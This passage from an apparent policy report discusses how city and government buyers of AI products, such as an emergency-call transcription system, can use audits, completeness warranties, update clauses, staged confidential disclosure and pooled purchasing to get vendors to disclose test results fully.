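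A confidential report helps a buyer only if the summary contains the facts that matter. At a minimum, it should give the number and subjects of the material results that the auditor found missing from the company's public documents. From "two, on dialects and on a customer trial", the city would know what to request, and the company would not have revealed any method.

The security objection is strongest for model weights, which a thief could copy and use. Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, since every additional person with access might leak something. But someone looking for an unreported test result doesn't need the weights, so their sensitivity doesn't justify withholding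 the company's test register.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. A ten-person vendor can't host a team for eight weeks, and a small town can't pay for one. But the audit can be much smaller. Comparing one register with three published results, checking 60 jobs and interviewing three people might take a few days. Agencies that buy the same product could also share the cost, perhaps through a group like the GovAI Coalition.

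An auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain business from its proposals, but the same is true of anyone with experience of the work.

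### The White House agreement on self-policing

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to ABC News. Such a promise doesn't give buyers an independent check.

An outside auditor reviewing internal controls could check whether a company follows its own safety procedures but never compare the company's system cards with its register of evaluations. Buyers would learn about omissions only if the auditor's instructions include that comparison and allow the auditor to publish the result. A company that hires its auditor before anyone has set standards for the work may also decide much of the scope itself.

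## Which contract terms give a vendor reason to answer fully?

A city can negotiate its own contracts, though it has no say over the auditors that AI companies hire under the White House agreement. Suppose the city learns a year after signing that the transcription vendor left a failed trial out of its questionnaire answers. Many software contracts include a clause making the signed document the whole agreement. If the questionnaire isn't part of that document, the city may struggle to hold the vendor to its answers.

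### Turning an answer into a promise

The city should attach the completed questionnaire to the contract and state that it overrides the vendor's standard terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, proposed something similar in March 2026. Its draft AI clause would have overridden sellers' commercial licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

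A buyer that wants to enforce a vendor's answers as promises must include them in the contract. Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, staff must attach a completed form to the procurement file for any third-party AI system. That file is good evidence of what the vendor wrote, but filing the answers does not make them contract terms.

The vendor should also warrant, or formally promise, that its answers are complete as well as true. A vendor that answers "We measure word error rate separately for each major dialect" but leaves out a known 24% error rate for one dialect would satisfy a warranty of truth but break a warranty of completeness.

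Months can pass between a bid and a signature, so the vendor should confirm or correct its answers when it signs, and again whenever something important changes. A short clause might read:

> The answers in Schedule A are part of this contract. The Vendor promises that each answer is true, and that together they leave out nothing the Vendor knows that would probably change a reasonable buyer's decision to use the Product for emergency calls. The Vendor "knows" whatever its managers, engineers and sales staff know, and whatever a search of its test records, incident reports and customer complaints from the past three years would show. The Vendor will confirm or correct every answer on the day of signing, and again within ten working days of changing the speech model, a filter or a supplier, or of learning about a serious error or a test result that contradicts an answer. If an answer is incomplete,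 the City may withhold a fifth of each monthly payment until the Vendor completes it. If the missing fact was material, the City may also end the contract and recover the past year's fees. No limit on the Vendor's liability applies to facts it left out deliberately.

A lawyer would have to adapt this to local law, partly because courts may refuse to enforce a payment that punishes the vendor instead of compensating the city.

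New kinds of output should also trigger an update. In a 2025 podcast from NASPO, an association of American state purchasing officials, the procurement specialist Cari Miller described an AI system that a local government attached to rubbish trucks to find potholes. It also started reporting homeless camps, which nobody had intended.

### How qualifiers weaken the promise

Vendors' lawyers will try to weaken a promise of completeness, sometimes for good reasons. A company can't vouch for facts it has no way of knowing, and unless the promise covers only important facts, the company would have to report every trivial bug.

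| Wording | How the vendor could leave out the failed trial | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| "To our knowledge" | The manager who signs has never heard of it | Knowledge includes what named staff know and what named records contain |
| "Material" results | The vendor decides that a trial elsewhere doesn't matter to this city | Failed trials always count, as do error rates above the city's limit |
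| "As of the date of this bid" | The trial failed a week later | The vendor renews its answers at signing |
| "Reasonable efforts" to update | The vendor says it was too busy | The vendor has a fixed number of days |

In California state contracts, the Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP* requires a contractor to notify the state if it supplies a generative AI product it hasn't previously reported. A contractor that just uses such AI to produce what it delivers must do so only when that use has a material impact on the system's functions, the state's risk or the contract's performance.

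California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* define material impact strictly. In one version, an impact is material only if failing to do the AI-assisted work properly would materially breach the contract. The contractor therefore has to predict how serious a failure would be, and it benefits from predicting a minor one. The remedy is stronger, because a court can order the contractor to stop supplying any AI it didn't report.

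California's Department of General Services also has a form without that qualifier, the *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). It requires the names and owners of all models in a product, and a statement that the signatory has reported any generative AI use in the contract. This makes it harder to hide a model, though the statement doesn't cover how well the model works.

A vendor can also undo most of a promise with a disclaimer. In one of Law Insider's *Responsible AI Sample Clauses*, the supplier agrees to commission an independent bias audit every year and share the report on request. The customer must then acknowledge that the audits are "for illustrative purposes", and the supplier gives no warranty that the results suit the customer's own use. The report may still be worth reading, but the customer would find it hard to rely on in a dispute.

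### How much a breach must cost

Even a well-written promise may not change a vendor's behaviour if breaking it costs the vendor little. Suppose a vendor would make a $100,000 profit on a contract, and has a 60% chance of winning the contract if it hides a failed trial but only a 20% chance if it discloses the trial. Disclosure reduces its expected profit from $60,000 to $20,000.

Let q be the chance that the city discovers the omission after signing, and L the amount the vendor then loses. Disclosure pays better when

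0.6 × (100,000 − qL) < 20,000

which means that qL must be more than about $66,700. If the city has a one in four chance of finding out, L must exceed $267,000. If audit rights raise that chance to 80%, a loss of about $83,000 is enough.

A cap on liability can leave the vendor with too little reason to keep the promise. An article in the National Law Review describes the typical cap as a multiple of the customer's payments that depends on how sensitive the data is and how foreseeable the harm is. If the cap in this example were $120,000, the city would need a better than 56% chance of discovering the omission to give the vendor reason to disclose. The article recommends exceptions to the cap for matters such as data breaches, and a buyer can also ask for an exception for deliberate omissions.

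These figures are invented and ignore the vendor's reputation, which gives it another reason to be honest. But a small city can often improve its chance of discovering an omission more easily than it can collect a large sum from a ten-person company.

### What existing instruments require

Buyers can borrow from several documents. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides terms that public bodies can add to a contract. The US General Services Administration has proposed a clause for federal contracts. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes the GovAI Coalition's template vendor agreement. The engineering association IEEE sells a standard, IEEE 3119 (2025), on how governments should buy AI.

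| Instrument | What the vendor must disclose | Audit rights | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses, February 2025 version | Technical documentation, instructions, risk records and test reports | Once a year or after a substantial modification | A deadline for repairs, then default |
| GSA's proposed clause, June 2026 version | Documentation, except trade secrets | Buyers should check the final text | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem before GSA can terminate for cause |
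| GovAI Coalition vendor agreement | An up-to-date FactSheet | Auditing is one of its ten provisions | Agencies should check the terms they adopt |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Whatever the buyer puts in the contract | Whatever the buyer puts in the contract | Whatever the buyer puts in the contract |

The EU clauses are the most detailed. At delivery, the supplier must provide complete and correct instructions, and technical documentation that includes accuracy for particular groups where applicable. The documentation must also contain test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. A transcription vendor that withheld its results for individual dialects would probably break these terms.

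Under the EU clauses, auditors can interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions, and it pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. A supplier that misses the deadline for repairs is in default, and the buyer's remedies then depend on the rest of the contract and the applicable law.

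The supplier must revise the technical documentation after every "substantial modification", but this term covers only changes that its original assessment didn't anticipate and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. A supplier that replaces the speech model and decides the product still complies may not have to update the documentation. It must still keep its risk records current and send the buyer each new version.

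According to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the clauses are a working document, not the Commission's official position, and public bodies can choose whether to use them. The Commission also offers a lighter version for lower-risk systems. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 changes "really minor" and complains that the accompanying commentary includes little on how to put the clauses into practice.

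American federal rules leave more to each agency. Under a December 2025 White House budget office memo on buying language models, an agency may require details of system prompts, safety filters, evaluation results and third-party changes, depending on how it plans to use the model, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). The agency might not receive these details unless it asks for them.

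GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used to carry out a contract (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). The June version concentrates on language models that process government data (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several new protections for contractors, including the trade-secret exemption and a cap on what they might owe for decommissioning a system. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

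The trade-secret exemption could matter a lot, since some vendors call even basic performance figures proprietary. The contract should require the vendor to list whatever it withholds under the exemption, so the buyer can tell whether the vendor is protecting a secret method or hiding an embarrassing result.

Agencies attach the GovAI Coalition's agreement to their purchasing contracts as a legally binding addition. The vendor must submit a FactSheet and keep it updated, but a current FactSheet can still name a metric without giving a number. An agency that uses the agreement should make sure its contract also requires the vendor to promise that the FactSheet is complete.

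IEEE 3119 guides the buyer through six processes, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*. The standard can help an agency decide what to demand, but a vendor has no obligation under the standard to meet those demands until they are in a contract.

### Confidential disclosure in stages

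Vendors fear that competitors will read their answers, often through public-records requests. A city can reduce this risk by asking for the more sensitive information later and showing it to fewer people.

| Stage | What the vendor provides | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | An answer status for every question, the most material results, and the number and subjects of other tests | All evaluators, and possibly the public |
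| Finalists | Results for every dialect and details of failed trials | Named reviewers under a confidentiality agreement |
| Before signing | Full test reports and relevant supplier contracts | One or two experts, at the vendor's office if necessary |
| After signing | Updates, incident reports and logs | The contract manager and any auditor |

In the first stage, the vendor should still disclose the error rate for the dialect its system handles worst, but its prompts and other methods can usually wait, and the city may never need them.

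A confidentiality agreement can't override a public-records law. Many such laws protect trade secrets, but an error rate may not qualify as one, so the city should get legal advice before it promises secrecy. It may help if reviewers read a document at the vendor's office and don't keep a copy, although the law might still cover their notes.

Secrecy also harms the people it excludes. Residents can't object to an error rate they never see, and the next city has to start its review from the beginning. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) argues that public transparency is necessary because even a very good expert may miss errors in a complex system.

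The city can limit this drawback by publishing the subject of each confidential answer, the reason for secrecy and the date the secrecy ends. It should refuse to keep error rates secret when the errors affect residents' safety. An optional EU clause goes further and lets the buyer publish the technical documentation and instructions in a public register.

### When the developer won't tell the vendor

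A vendor can't warrant facts that only the model's developer knows. The EU clauses on data are written as if the supplier or its subcontractors had full access to the datasets, but a small company that pays to use a model from OpenAI or Google is unlikely to have that access. The vendor can at least name the model and its version, show the city what it asked the developer, and pass on the reply.

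The contract can also pass duties up the supply chain. GSA's March draft would have made contractors responsible for their service providers' compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. A large federal contractor might persuade a developer to accept matching terms, but a ten-person vendor probably couldn't, and would have to withdraw or promise something it can't check. A small vendor could more realistically promise to forward any relevant notice from the developer within a few days, and to use a fixed model version where the developer offers one.

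The city doesn't need to know whether the training data included a particular dialect if it can measure the error rate on its own recordings. Testing can't establish whether the developer had permission to use the data, but the contract can specify who pays if it didn't. Under the EU clauses, the supplier must cover intellectual property claims arising from the buyer's use of the system. That protection depends on whether the supplier has enough money or insurance to pay.

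The buyer can also adjust the price. If the city sees a 5% chance that a copyright ruling will force it to replace the software at a cost of $200,000, the expected cost is $10,000. An otherwise identical product with clear licences would be worth about $10,000 more to the city, or even more if it couldn't easily absorb the loss. If the unknown concerns safety, the city could restrict the software to its non-emergency line until it has enough evidence from its own calls.

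### What small buyers can do

A small town buying a standard product may have to accept the vendor's contract or go without. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises such buyers to compare the vendor's standard terms with their own requirements. It warns that unrealistic demands can delay or prevent a deal, and that even the strictest contract won't remove every risk.

The town should therefore reserve its strictest demands for the systems that could do the most harm. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) includes independent checks of performance claims and audit rights for outside experts among its extra terms for substantial-risk systems. For a cheap, low-risk tool, signed answers to three questions may be enough.

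The town should also get its answers before the pilot begins, while it can still easily turn the product down. In the NASPO podcast, Gisele Waters, who chaired the work on IEEE 3119, warned that free pilots can leave an agency dependent on a product it never properly reviewed.

Towns can bargain more effectively when they do it together. State and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchasing in 2019, more than twice as much as the federal government, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*. The GovAI Coalition launched a shared AI Contract Hub in February 2025 (Andrews, 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*).

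Omissions are also riskier for the vendor when buyers share their findings. If each of 20 towns has an independent 10% chance of discovering the failed trial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. In the earlier example, the loss needed to deter the vendor would fall from about $667,000 to about $76,000 per town. This works only if the towns' confidentiality agreements allow them to share findings with one another.

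When towns plan a joint review, each may wait for another to pay, and a mistake in the review affects all of them. A town whose callers speak differently from those in neighbouring towns should still test the software on some of its own recordings.

### Do such terms improve disclosure?

Some government contracts probably lack terms like these. The Federation of American Scientists found more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida alone, and warns that agencies may not ask about bias testing or require vendors to disclose how a model makes decisions.

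It is also unclear whether vendors disclose more when a contract includes completeness warranties and update duties. The case for these terms rests on reasoning about incentives, not measured results. A warranty could backfire if cautious lawyers shortened every answer, or if vendors attached hundreds of pages to avoid leaving anything out.

The GovAI Coalition could test this by randomly giving some vendors a form with a completeness warranty and others the same form without one. In the earlier sample of FactSheets, 46% included a performance result. The coalition would need roughly 100 vendors in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase to 66%. It would also have to check some answers against test records, because a vendor that writes more may still leave out important results.
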